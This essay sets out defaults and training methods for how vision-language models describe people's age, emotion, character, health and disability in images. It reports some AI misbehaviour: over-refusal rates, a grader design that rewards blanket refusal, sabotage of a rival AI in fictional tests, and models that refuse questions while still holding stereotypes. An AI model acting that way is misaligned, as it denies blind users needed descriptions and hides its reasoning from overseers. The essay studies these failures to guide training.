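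The main exception is again a race the person has stated, and the model should use the person's own word, such as "Tamil", rather than a broader one like "Asian". If a picture is about race, as with the march, the model may say what race most of a group appears to be. If a user asks directly what race a stranger looks, the model can say how people in a particular country might see them and that others might disagree. In the EU, it may have to describe only visible features, because even the apparent ethnicity of an identifiable person can be sensitive data.

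Critics would say a model could apply "when it matters" as unevenly as museum writers could apply MCA Chicago's similar rule. A model that describes everyone's skin if it describes anyone's does less damage, but it could still be unfair about when to mention skin. Two of the blind readers Bennett and colleagues interviewed would also object that a sighted describer who thinks "Black" and writes "dark brown skin" is keeping an assumption to themselves.

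## Setting the rule for age, emotion and disability

A photograph is fair evidence of a person's age, weaker evidence of what they feel, and almost no evidence of their character. A model should therefore give rough ages, describe expressions before it discusses feelings, and decline to judge character from a face. For disability, it should name visible equipment and leave statements about conditions and identities to people who know about them.

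### How accurately software estimates age

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing test of age estimation software. Its main measure is the mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true age in either direction. In 2014, NIST found that the best program had an error of 4.3 years on a set of visa photographs and came within five years of the true age for 67% of people. By 2024, NIST had measured an error of 3.1 years on the same photographs.

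*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) gives fuller results. As of August 2025, it covered 33 programs tested on photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. For people aged 18 to 24, the best program on each of the four sets of photographs had an error of 1.9 to 2.6 years. The largest error was 10.5 years.

The programs have kept improving. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that a program submitted in February 2026 had the lowest error of any program for South Asian women, at 2.5 years. By May, average errors and differences between groups were falling among the newest programs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

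A program with a low average error can still make large errors for some groups. Innovatrics's program, one of the most accurate in the August 2025 results, judged 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa to be 25 or older. It made the same mistake with 2% of East African boys and with none of the boys born in Eastern Europe. The groups were small, so the 17% could be off by about four percentage points, which is too little to explain the gap. Most programs also did worse on webcam pictures from border crossings than on office portraits. The webcam pictures have lower contrast and people often face away from the camera, and many of the photographs that people upload to an assistant are even worse.

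Vision-language models estimate age well without special training. In *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that these models had lower errors than specialised software. Even models from 2024 were useful. In *VLAgeBench* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an error of 3.4 years on one collection of faces and came within five years for 81% of them. GPT-4o had an error of 4.9 years on another collection, which included people aged up to 116.

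*When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2026) found that models often recognise a celebrity and report an age from memory instead of estimating it from the face. Google's Gemma 3 estimated Will Smith's age as 50 in a photograph taken when he was 32, because it relied on his age around the end of its training data. Models also mistake ordinary people for celebrities. The researchers collected about 200 images from videos that appeared after the models' training, so the models could not have learned to recognise the people in them. For 18% of these images, the internal activity of Qwen 3.5 still resembled its activity when it recognised someone.

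Telling the models to ignore who the person was made no difference. When Imgrund and colleagues instead shifted the models' internal activity towards the pattern for unfamiliar faces, the average error fell by about 11%, and by 25% in the best case. A rule against naming strangers would not have fixed the problem, because a model can leave out a name and still report that person's age.

### A number, a band or a life stage

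A model can state an age as a number ("63"), a band ("in her sixties") or a life stage ("an older adult"). An exact number will usually be wrong. For a band, a simple formula gives the risk. Suppose people's ages are spread evenly across a band *w* years wide. An estimate that is *e* years out falls into a neighbouring band with probability *e*/*w*, provided that *e* is no larger than *w*. Averaged over everyone, this gives

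share of people in the wrong band = mean absolute error / *w*

| Width of the band | Wrong if the average error is 2.5 years | Wrong if it is 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years, such as "in her sixties" | 25% | 50% |
| 20 years | 12.5% | 25% |
| 40 years, such as adults from 25 to 65 | 6% | 12.5% |

Much of the risk of narrow age bands comes from their fixed edges. A model that estimates 59 for a woman of 61 is only two years out, but "in her fifties" is false. A range centred on the estimate, such as "about 54 to 64", avoids this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ranges would have been right for 81% of the faces in the first collection. By the formula's estimate, fixed decades would have been right for about 66%.

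By default, published alt text should describe **age** by life stage, such as "baby", "child" or "older adult", and only when the stage is clear from the picture. "Person" is enough for most adults. If a user asks in conversation how old someone looks, the model should give a range of ten years or more and mention the main clues, such as grey hair. It should use a wider range when the picture is poor.

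The main exception is when the user, a caption or the person pictured gives the age. A birthday cake with "60" on it is also good evidence if the picture shows whose cake it is. A blind user who asks how old they look in their own photo should get the same kind of range as anyone else, since they already know their age and want to know how old they look to others.

### Telling a child from an adult

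The difference between 16 and 21 can change what a model should do, though the difference between 43 and 48 rarely does. It matters, for example, when a user asks for a sexualised description of a person in a photograph or wants help meeting them. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026), which reviews research for a system that detects child labour, notes that researchers who study under-age detection measure how often software takes minors for adults as well as its average error. Accuracy is also poor for adolescents, whose ages fall on either side of legal limits.

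Shops and websites deal with this by setting the limit higher than the law does. Under a policy called Challenge 25, anyone who looks under 25 has to prove that they are at least 18. In tests by Hanaoka and colleagues, a program from Regula judged 0.1% of 14-year-olds and 2.4% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or older. A higher limit catches more minors but also requires more adults to show proof. With Cognitec's program, raising the limit from 22 to 31 cut the weighted share of minors who passed from 3% to 0.1%, but increased the share of adults who had to show proof from about 8% to 26%.

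A model needs a similar margin, because treating a child as an adult does much more harm than treating an adult as a child. If it does 99 times as much harm, the model should take the precautions it would take for a child whenever the chance that the person is under 18 exceeds 1%. It will then take those precautions for some young-looking adults too, but only for the few requests where age matters. The model can still describe the person's clothes and what they are doing.

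The precautions don't require the model to state an age. It can write "a young person" and decline the sexualised description without saying that the person is a minor, which might be false.

If other software acts on a model's age estimate, the developer has to decide what happens when the model refuses to give one. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), GPT-4o gave no usable answer in any of 84 attempts to judge from a voice recording whether a child was over 18. The error rate for these attempts is 0% if the software treats a missing answer as "child" and 100% if it treats a missing answer as "adult". The same would apply to photographs.

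### Smiling, looking happy and being happy

Readers often treat "she is smiling", "she looks happy" and "she is happy" as equivalent, but the three statements need different evidence.

The case for reading feelings from faces goes back to Charles Darwin, who argued in 1872 that emotions are universal and show in the face. *When You're Smiling* sets out the modern version, in which each emotion has a core facial configuration and people depart from it for reasons such as suppressing their feelings or following cultural rules about showing them. In the 1960s, the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen began testing the idea across cultures. *Social perception inferences of computer-generated faces* describes later support, including a study in which people in 27 countries showed significant agreement on the expressions for anger, disgust, happiness, fear, sadness and surprise.

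This is good evidence that many people call a scowl "anger", but a describer needs to know how likely a scowling person is to be angry. That depends partly on how often angry people scowl (the expression's reliability) and how rarely people who aren't angry do (its specificity).

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors who had posed in response to detailed scenarios. Participants rated how strongly each scenario evoked 13 emotions, and the researchers coded the actors' facial movements. Fear, happiness and surprise were linked to particular facial configurations with moderate reliability and specificity, but the other emotions, including anger, were not. A second group of participants rated the photographs with and without the scenarios, and often inferred different emotions once they knew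 the situation. Actors' poses don't represent everyday behaviour, but actors are trained to show feelings clearly, so ordinary faces are unlikely to be much easier to read.

Other studies question whether people everywhere agree on the labels. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence of universal emotion perception. In *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces*, Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021) note that observers can find it hard to agree about emotional expressions, citing a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and others. In *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023) write that people express emotion through movement and the whole body, much of which a still photograph of a face leaves out.

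*Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) takes a middle position. It proposes that parts of an expression reflect how a person is evaluating a situation, and that observers infer that evaluation before they name an emotion. A lowered brow might then show that someone has met a difficulty, which would fit both anger and hard thinking.

A model can describe a face without settling this dispute. Even those who think every emotion has a core expression accept that people suppress expressions and put on polite ones, and a single photograph seldom shows whether someone is doing so. Their view therefore supports "looks happy" much better than "is happy".

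Although context helps people interpret faces, it can mislead a model. Panda and colleagues give the example of an image of a person working at a desk. Given a neutral prompt, the model described a calm, professional workspace. When the prompt mentioned that the person might have a mental health disorder, the model described the person in the same image as "seemingly withdrawn and tense" and took the lighting as a possible sign of emotional strain.

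**For emotion**, the model should by default describe the expression and the action in ordinary words, such as "smiling", "crying" or "shouting with a raised fist". "Smiling" is at least as accurate as "the corners of her mouth are raised" and is easier to follow. If a user asks how someone feels, the model should describe the expression, then say what feeling it suggests and what else could explain it. A sighted user would already have formed an impression of the person's feelings from the image.

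If the person in an image has said how they feel, the model can report that feeling as a fact and give the source. It can also name the emotion that an artist has plainly given a cartoon character, because the character has no hidden feelings that the model could misread. When a user wants to assess employees or students, the model should describe only their expressions, because EU law bans most emotion inference in workplaces and education.

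### Why agreement about character proves little

People judge a stranger's character quickly and without trying. Keles and colleagues write that most such judgments are either known to be invalid or of unknown validity. Observers can still agree with each other. If most people believe that wide-eyed faces are honest, they will rate those faces similarly, whether or not the belief is true.

Software can learn to reproduce the same belief. Keles and colleagues used participants' ratings of 183 white faces with neutral expressions on 14 attributes, including "trustworthy" and "threatening". They described each face with numbers from existing neural networks, one built to recognise people and another to recognise objects, and fitted a simple statistical model to predict the ratings from those numbers. Earlier studies had shown that this approach can predict ratings of new faces, although the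 networks had never been trained to judge character.

A system like this predicts what strangers will think of a face. It would score just as well if the people who looked trustworthy were less honest than everyone else. Adding more raters would only measure the stereotype more precisely. To test whether the system detects honesty, researchers would have to compare its output with behaviour, such as whether people return money they could keep.

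The labels can also misrepresent which stereotype the software has learned. Many judgments of faces are closely related, and two to four underlying dimensions account for most of them. Keles and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict who looks like a criminal may instead have learned who looks masculine, if raters associate the two.

Research that Keles and colleagues cite links these impressions to election results, hiring and court sentences. A model that tells a recruiter an applicant "looks competent" would pass on the same prejudice and make it seem objective.

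By default, the model should say that a photograph can't show a person's **character**. Most people surveyed about software that judges faces said the same. "Appears trustworthy" is no better than "is trustworthy", because it still presents a stereotype as information about the person. The model can describe relevant facts, such as a uniform or what someone is doing. As an exception, if users ask how their own profile picture may come across, the model can say that some viewers may find a smile and direct gaze friendly, because this is a statement about the viewers.

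### Health and rare conditions

Some illnesses do have visible signs. Even a good test for one can be wrong most of the time if few people have the condition. Suppose software catches 95% of the people who have a condition and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't, and 2% of people have it. Out of 10,000 people:

- 200 have the condition, and the software flags 190 of them.
- 9,800 do not have it, and the software flags 490 of them.

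Of the 680 people it flags, 190 have the condition, or about 28%. In general, if *s* is the share of cases that the test catches, *f* is the share of other people it wrongly flags, and *r* is the share of people who have the condition, then the probability that a flagged person has it is

*sr* / (*sr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

If only 0.2% of people have the condition, the share of positives that are correct falls to about 4%. If half the people in the test set have it, the share rises to 95%, so developers who test on equal numbers of sick and healthy people can get a misleadingly high figure. For 90% of positives to be correct when 2% of people have the condition, the software could wrongly flag no more than about 0.2% of healthy people.

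The same reasoning applies to a lowered brow. If few people at a meeting are angry and many are concentrating, most of those with lowered brows will not be angry, even if anger usually lowers the brow.

By default, a model should describe visible signs of health without diagnosing anyone or calling them "unhealthy". It can mention a bandage or a rash if it is relevant to the image, but it should not suggest a cause. The rule changes when users ask about their own bodies. A user who shares a photo of a patch on their arm and says it is sore and itchy has chosen to disclose this information, which makes some explanations more likely. The model can then discuss possible causes and say when to see a doctor.

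Emergencies are another exception. If a photograph the user has just taken shows someone lying motionless or with one side of their face drooping, the model should say so and advise the user to call for help, because a missed stroke does far more harm than a false alarm.

### Equipment, impairment, diagnosis and identity

Statements about disability are easy to run together. The table separates four that a model might make about the speaker at the public meeting.

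| What the statement concerns | Example | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Device | "Sits in a wheelchair" | The photograph |
| Apparent impairment | "Seems unable to walk" | Seldom a photograph, since many wheelchair users can walk a little |
| Diagnosis | "Has multiple sclerosis" | The person or their medical records |
| Identity | "Is disabled" | The person |

An assistive device doesn't reveal a diagnosis, and someone with a diagnosis may not consider themselves disabled. Many Deaf people, for instance, think of themselves as members of a community with its own language.

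Most pictures show no assistive device, but this is poor evidence that nobody in them is disabled, because deafness, epilepsy, chronic pain and dyslexia are usually invisible in a photograph. A model should never describe someone as "able-bodied" or say that no one in a group has a disability. If a user asks, it can say that it sees no mobility aids or other equipment, and that many disabilities aren't visible.

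Some people choose to signal a hidden disability, for example by wearing a green lanyard with a sunflower pattern. The description "a lanyard with sunflowers" is accurate, but most readers won't know what the lanyard means. If a reader asks, the model can explain what the design commonly signals without guessing which disability the wearer has.

### What models do when a prompt mentions a disability

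Panda and colleagues tested how information about disability changes a description. They used 200 realistic synthetic images of people at work and in everyday activities, evenly balanced by gender and race. Each of 15 models described every image once with a neutral prompt and nine more times with prompts stating that the person might have a particular kind of disability. That gave 1,800 pairs of descriptions per model.

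A language model then compared the two descriptions in each pair, checking for unsupported inferences, stereotypes, pitying language and refusals to describe the person fully. Annotators with experience of disability checked a sample, and their judgements agreed closely with the language model's. The researchers also repeated the test with a prompt that told the models to avoid these problems. The table shows six of the 15 models.

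| Model | Unsupported inferences | Full or partial refusals | Unsupported inferences with the corrective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.3% | 0.2% | 31.9% |
| Pixtral 12B | 76.3% | 6.4% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.1% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 36.8% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 41.7% | 0% |

GPT-4o made few unsupported inferences, but it often failed to give the full description a blind reader needs. The corrective prompt barely changed that, and refusals by the smaller GPT-4o mini rose from 22% to 41%. Open stereotypes and pity were much rarer than speculation, and neither appeared in more than 14% of any model's pairs.

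Speculation was most common when the prompt mentioned sensory or cognitive disabilities (73%) or hearing disabilities (59%). It was least common for developmental disabilities (23%), partly because models refused more often. Models speculated most about white men and stayed closest to the visible facts when describing Black women. Panda and colleagues also used photographs of 1,045 people to train two small models to prefer the neutral descriptions. This reduced speculation more than the corrective prompt did.

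The audit's results don't show what a model infers when an image contains a wheelchair or a white cane, because the disability appeared only in the prompt. The wording may also have encouraged speculation, since an instruction to describe someone "considering they may have" a disorder could reasonably be read as a request to connect the disorder to the image. The language model that judged the descriptions never saw the images, so it measured how far the two descriptions differed rather than whether either was accurate.

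The results still matter for assistants, because users often supply such information. If someone uploads a photograph and writes "this is my deaf colleague at her desk", the model should describe the desk and the colleague much as it would if the user hadn't mentioned her deafness. It should not suggest that she is lonely because the office is empty, or call her brave for doing ordinary work.

**For disability**, the model should by default name a visible assistive device in neutral words, such as "uses a wheelchair" rather than "confined to a wheelchair". It should include the device when one person is the main subject or when a user asks what someone looks like. In a crowd, it should mention the device only if it matters to the picture. It should not infer an impairment, a diagnosis or an identity. A style guide for journalists that Panda and colleagues cite likewise recommends mentioning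 disability only when relevant, and avoiding both tragic and inspirational framing.

The main exception is when the information comes from the depicted person or a reliable caption. If an athlete describes herself as disabled, the model should use her word when the disability is relevant. The model can also write "guide dog" when the dog is wearing a guide dog's harness, which has a rigid handle.

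Disability advocates could object that this default treats "disabled" as a word to avoid, although many people use it with pride. The objection has some merit and is a good reason for the model to use the word readily once someone calls themselves disabled, though a wheelchair alone does not show that they do.

### Describing the speaker at the meeting

The newspaper's caption reads "Retired nurse Leela Marsh opposes the clinic's closure." Given the caption and the photograph, the model could write the alt text "Leela Marsh, who has short grey hair and uses a wheelchair, speaks into a microphone at a public meeting, her brow lowered." The alt text doesn't need to mention her age, because readers already know from the caption that she is retired.

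A blind subscriber might then ask about things the alt text leaves out.

| Question | A suitable answer |
|---|---|
| "How old is she?" | "She looks somewhere between 55 and 75. Her hair is grey, and the caption says she is retired." |
| "Is she angry?" | "Her brow is lowered, so she may look angry or stern. She could also be concentrating or squinting at the lights." |
| "What's wrong with her?" | "She uses a wheelchair. The photograph doesn't show why." |
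| "Does she seem honest?" | "A photograph can't show that. I can help you check what she said about the clinic." |

If the article quotes Marsh as saying she is furious about the closure and has used a wheelchair since a spinal injury, the answers to the second and third questions change. The model can then report both facts and attribute them to her.

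## Training a model to follow the rule

To get answers like these about Leela Marsh, a developer has to write the rule down, change the text the model learns from, and reward the answers that comply. Most published work on images has trained models to leave out gender, race or age altogether. A blanket omission is easier to teach than a rule with exceptions, but it would fail many blind readers.

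### Writing the rule down

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec illustrates its principles with short prompts, often hard ones near the boundary between right and wrong. Most prompts come with one answer that complies and one that doesn't. OpenAI includes only a few of these examples and relies on larger test sets for rarer situations.

Training a model to follow a rule about describing people requires examples of two kinds of bad answer, because the model can break the rule by guessing or by withholding information. The entries below concern the photograph of the public meeting and assume that the newspaper's caption names Marsh and that its article calls her "she".

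| Request | Good answer | Says too much | Says too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newspaper wants alt text | "Leela Marsh, who has short grey hair and uses a wheelchair, speaks into a microphone at a public meeting, her brow lowered." | "An angry, disabled South Asian woman confronts the council." | "A person at a meeting." |
| A blind subscriber asks, "What does she look like?" | "She has brown skin and short grey hair. She is sitting in a wheelchair, and her brow is lowered as she speaks." | "She's a frail Indian lady who seems bitter." | "I can't describe people's appearance." |
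| An employer asks, "Would she stay calm with patients?" | "A photograph can't show that. I can help you write interview questions about it." | "She looks tense, so probably not." | "I can't help with that." |

The wheelchair appears in the first two good answers but not in the third, where it is irrelevant to the question and the employer could hold it against her.

Each entry should also include its reason and come with variants that change one fact. For example, without the caption and article, the model must leave out the speaker's name. A counterfactual pair, made up of the original image and a copy with only the speaker's skin lightened, teaches the model to mention pale skin wherever it would mention brown skin.

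Software can write some of this material. *Unsafe2Safe*, a system for anonymising photographs, has a vision-language model write two captions for an image, one that mentions sensitive attributes and one that leaves them out. But it sorts captions by what they mention, while in the entries above, whether a detail is appropriate depends on the request.

### Rewriting the training text

Kim, Sirnam and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-LLaVA*, searched the training data of LLaVA, a widely copied open model. The answers in its instruction data contained about 200,000 references to gender, 26,300 to age and 5,500 to race. The researchers then had GPT-4o clean the data under three rules:

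- If a question asks for someone's age, gender, race, weight or eye colour, replace the answer with a standard refusal.
- If an answer volunteers one of these, substitute a neutral word, so that "A young Asian man is reading a book" becomes "A person is reading a book."
- Leave everything else alone.

The supplement to a later version, *Safe-LLaVA* (2026), reports a manual check of 500 samples, which found such an attribute in 146. GPT-4o had fixed 132 of these, missed five, and flagged nine without fixing them. It had also flagged 28 samples that contained nothing sensitive. If it fails on gender words at the same rate, about 19,000 of the 200,000 references would remain.

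The defaults for gender, race, age, emotion and disability call for more selective rewriting.

1. **Keep what people say about themselves.** If a page quotes a poet who calls herself Tamil, the caption should keep the word. A developer can seldom tell from a caption alone whether its writer knew or guessed, so the page has to stay with the image.
2. **Replace unsupported categories with visible features.** "A Latina woman" might become "a person with brown skin and long black hair". The rewriter has to look at the picture, because the original words don't mention the hair.
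3. **Cut guessed feelings, motives and relationships, but keep the action.** "Her boss is telling her off" becomes "two people stand facing each other, one with folded arms".
4. **Even out the mentions.** If a caption gives the skin colour of one colleague out of five, the rewriter adds the other four or removes the one.

### What simple deletion loses

A word list takes much less compute than a model that looks at each image and rewrites its caption. *Balancing the Picture* (2023) uses a word list to change "wife" to "partner" and "boy" to "child". Such substitutions can make a true caption false. "The first woman to win the prize" becomes "the first person to win the prize", which is false if a man won it earlier. A similar list for race would remove "Black" from a caption about a civil rights march, along with any words that people chose to describe themselves.

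*Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) trained a captioning model on gender-neutral captions and argued that it could attend better to what was happening in the picture, since no guess about gender influenced the rest of the sentence. However, the human captions used for testing shared the annotators' bias, so the model could no longer use biased guesses about gender to help match them.

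Switching a trained model abruptly to neutral captions could make it forget much of what it knew. To reduce this risk, *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (2023) raised the chance of showing the model a neutral caption from 15% at the start to 100% by the end. It compared the result with the original model after an extra round of training without neutral captions.

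*Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (2020) kept the gender words in the captions and trained a model to use them when the evidence was clear and to write "person" when it wasn't, much as Burns and colleagues had done with Equalizer. A model trained this way can still answer a blind reader who asks about gender, but one trained only on neutral captions may not be able to.

Deleting words also leaves the images unchanged. When a model classified LLaVA's training images, it labelled about 233,000 as showing a man and 147,000 as showing a woman. Of the images it classified by race, it labelled 71% as white. The vision encoder, which is usually trained earlier, also keeps the associations it learned then.

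### Fine-tuning on examples

Fine-tuning on the good answers makes the model more likely to produce each of their words. Kim and colleagues trained two models, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on their cleaned data. They kept the design and settings of existing models so that only the data differed. The trained models consistently refused direct questions about the five attributes and disclosed those attributes much less often in descriptions.

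The larger model scored within a point of the original or slightly higher on five general tests. Material about people had been removed from these tests, so the scores don't show whether the model's descriptions of people were still useful. The cleaned data also taught it to refuse to state eye colour, the same refusal that had frustrated a blind participant in the diary study.

Direct questions and open descriptions need separate examples. *Safe-LLaVA* reports that GPT-4o refused every direct question about the five attributes but disclosed at least one of them in about 64% of its open descriptions.

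In *PrivMark*, Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026) found a possible reason inside three smaller models. They measured how a model's internal activity differs between giving a discreet description and a revealing one, and between refusing a direct question and answering it. Each difference is a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers. The two directions were nearly at right angles, so pushing a model along one hardly moves it along the other. A developer who trains a model only to refuse therefore can't assume its descriptions will be discreet. Gender was the hardest attribute to suppress, because ordinary nouns and pronouns reveal it.

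Xing and colleagues used these directions to alter photographs and left the models unchanged. Slight changes to the pixels cut one model's mentions of the attributes by 86%, but also lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures from 61% to 46%. Retraining a model avoids that particular damage, but a developer should still check for a similar loss.

### Preferences and graders

Preference training shows the model two answers to the same request and makes the better one more likely. *SPA-VL*, a dataset about harmful content in general, contains 100,788 items, each with a question, an image, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The entries for the public meeting could use the same format. The good answer to the subscriber would be chosen over both "a frail Indian lady" and the refusal, so the model would learn to avoid both errors.

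A developer can also have a language model grade the answers. The grader scores each answer using the written rule, the image and the request, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader needs the image to tell visible features from invented ones, and the page to recognise an identity the person has stated themselves.

Graders can also apply the same rule differently. In one test in *Safe-LLaVA*, Qwen2.5-VL was given questions about people's weight and told not to refuse. A GPT grader counted 2% of its responses as refusals, while a Gemini grader counted 96%. Under the grading instructions, vague answers such as "they look older" were not refusals, and the graders may have interpreted this differently. If a developer had used these graders to train the model to refuse, the Gemini grader would have rewarded almost every response and the GPT grader almost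 none. Before training starts, people should grade a sample of responses and compare their grades with the grader's.

### A score that teaches silence

Suppose a subscriber asks what Marsh looks like and the model produces three answers. In the first, it declines. In the second, it gives five visible features, each with a 96% chance of being right. In the third, it gives the same five and adds "South Asian" and "bitter", which the photograph does not support.

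The middle column shows the expected scores from a grader that deducts one point for every wrong or unsupported statement and gives no credit. On average, the five features reduce the score by 5 × 0.04, or 0.2 points.

| Answer | Penalties only | Credit for useful details |
|---|---|---|
| Declines | 0 | −2 |
| Gives five visible features | −0.2 | 4.0 |
| Adds two guesses | −2.2 | −4.0 |

Some forms of reinforcement learning make an answer more likely if it scores above the average of its group and less likely if it scores below. With penalties only, the average is −0.8, so training at first favors both refusing and describing visible features over guessing. A developer who sees the guesses disappear may conclude that training is going well. But without the guesses, the average of the remaining two answers rises to −0.1. Describing visible features now scores below average, so training makes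 it less likely until the model mostly declines. Better vision doesn't solve this, because describing features with 99.9% certainty would still score −0.005, which is lower than a refusal.

The right-hand column uses a different scale. Each correct detail that helps answer the request earns one point, each wrong or unsupported statement loses four, and declining a question that the model should answer under the rule loses two. On this scale, the five features earn 4.8 − 0.8, or 4.0, and the guesses lower the total to −4.0.

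This scale could also be gamed if every correct detail earned a point, because the model could raise its score by listing trivial details such as buttons and shoelaces. The grader should therefore credit only the details that people have listed in advance as useful for that image and request. For the employer's question about Marsh's calmness, the list would contain no details of her appearance, so the model would lose no points for declining to judge her.

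### Whose preferences the grader learns

Somebody has to write those lists and choose between answers. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers (2026)* describes a similar case, although its software scores generated images rather than descriptions. The researchers worked with three disability organisations: one in Kenya for people with vision impairments, one in Kenya for people of short stature and one in the United States for little people. Each had already collected 400 photographs showing how its members wanted to appear.

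After building agreement among members, a designated leader from each organisation rated AI-generated images from 1 to 5. The researchers asked for 300 ratings per organisation and trained a small vision-language model on each set. They then used Kendall's tau to compare the models' scores with the leaders' ratings of images made from new prompts. Tau is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The trained models reached 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50, while the same model without this training stayed near zero. The best general-purpose measure reached 0.15, 0.20 and 0.34, but the difference between it and the trained models was not statistically significant.

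When used as filters, the trained scorers let through 20 to 50% of the images that the leaders had rated poor and 69 to 90% of the good ones. The untrained model let through 95 to 100% of the poor images. Its failure suggests that a general model told to reward "respectful" descriptions may not reward the wording that a particular community finds respectful.

Relying on one leader gives the scorer a single standard and respects the community's choice of representative, but it hides disagreement within the community. Blind readers, for instance, disagree about when a description should mention race. When the leader for people with vision impairments rated images again, even the leader's own two sets of ratings agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.54.

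Descriptions also affect readers and the people depicted differently. An organisation of blind people can judge whether a description is useful, but it has no authority to decide for transgender people whether the wording respects them. A developer could ask readers' organisations to list the useful details and ask the groups depicted to judge the wording. Scoring usefulness and respect separately would keep a gain for readers from hiding a loss for the people shown.

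### Trained rules and company instructions

A developer can train a rule into the model or leave it to the deploying company, which can put it in the system prompt. A trained rule works without instructions and is harder for a user to remove, but it affects every product built on the model and takes new training to change. The deploying company can change an instruction in an afternoon, but the instruction works only if the model obeys it.

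Small models often don't follow the rule when a prompt states it. In another test in *Safe-LLaVA*, researchers told four small open models not to reveal private attributes such as race, gender and eye colour. The models refused between 0 and 8.5% of direct questions on average, as scored by the GPT grader. Larger models follow such instructions better. In the disability audit by Panda and colleagues, the corrective prompt reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's speculation but not GPT-4o's refusals. Instructions may therefore work better for reducing speculation than for reducing refusals.

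If a model will serve blind users, developers should probably train it to describe whatever is visible, with fixed limits only where the harm is serious, such as naming strangers from their faces. An app built on the model can then instruct it to give more detail about appearance than a general assistant would volunteer. If developers train the model never to mention appearance, the app's instructions might not be able to override that training.

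The October 2025 Model Spec from OpenAI has two levels of default that would suit such an app. Context can override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default. The amount of visual detail could be a guideline, so that a user who mentions a screen reader gets more. Leaving out a stranger's apparent race could be a user-level default, which the model drops only when someone asks directly.

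### Whether the training carries over

No training set can include every photograph and request, so the model has to apply the rule to new ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by testing older Claude models in fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to sabotage a rival AI's work. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

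A different set of examples, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times its size and did better on a broader audit. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their specification before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

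These results are a reason to give the model explanations along with the good answers, for example that a photo can show a wheelchair but not a diagnosis, though explanations don't guarantee success. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

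None of these three works tested descriptions of people. Kutasov and colleagues also think direct training makes sense for some narrow problems. It might be enough for a narrow rule such as "never state eye colour", but a rule that depends on the request, the page and what the person has said about themselves is much broader.

Kim and colleagues studied something closer to the subject, but they trained and tested on the same five attributes. Their results show that direct training changes what a model says about those five, but not whether the model would become more careful about religion or pregnancy. Panda and colleagues likewise targeted one kind of error in their training.

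The form of the request may matter as well. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding descriptions of software tools to chat training improved a model's behaviour in tasks where it uses tools, even though the training never required using them. A model that describes Marsh carefully in a chat might still write "angry woman" when filling in a "tags" field in an archive's software. The training examples should therefore include tags, forms and search filters.

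### How the training fails

Blanket refusal is the easiest failure to notice. The model declines to state hair colour, or describes the furniture but not the people. A warning sign during training is that answers get shorter while the grader's scores improve.

A model can also replace a forbidden gender word with a proxy. For example, it might stop writing "woman" but write "a person with long hair" for women and just "a person" for men whose hair is as long. This can happen if whoever rewrites the training captions swaps each gender word for a stereotypical feature. The model should apply the same standard for mentioning hair to everyone.

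Some models behave differently from one language to another. *MultiPriv* (2025), a privacy test in English and Chinese, reports that QvQ-72B-Preview refused 0.7% of the time on financial information in English and 28.9% of the time in Chinese. A model trained on English examples could do the opposite and state someone's ethnicity only when the user writes in another language. Translating the examples word for word wouldn't be enough, because languages mark gender differently.

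The hardest failure to detect is when a model stops mentioning an attribute but still infers and uses it. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) asked a Gemini and a GPT model whether people in 150 photographs were gay or straight, and both consistently refused. When shown two people and asked which was more likely to be gay, they refused in 92% and 91% of cases. But both edited photographs to make the person look "gay" or "straight" when asked. These systems still contained the stereotype despite their refusals, though the edits don't prove that the models infer anyone's orientation from an ordinary photograph.

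One sign of hidden use is that a model describes two people in the same terms but treats them differently, for example when choosing whose picture should illustrate an article about nurses. The model's explanations may not reveal why, since a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

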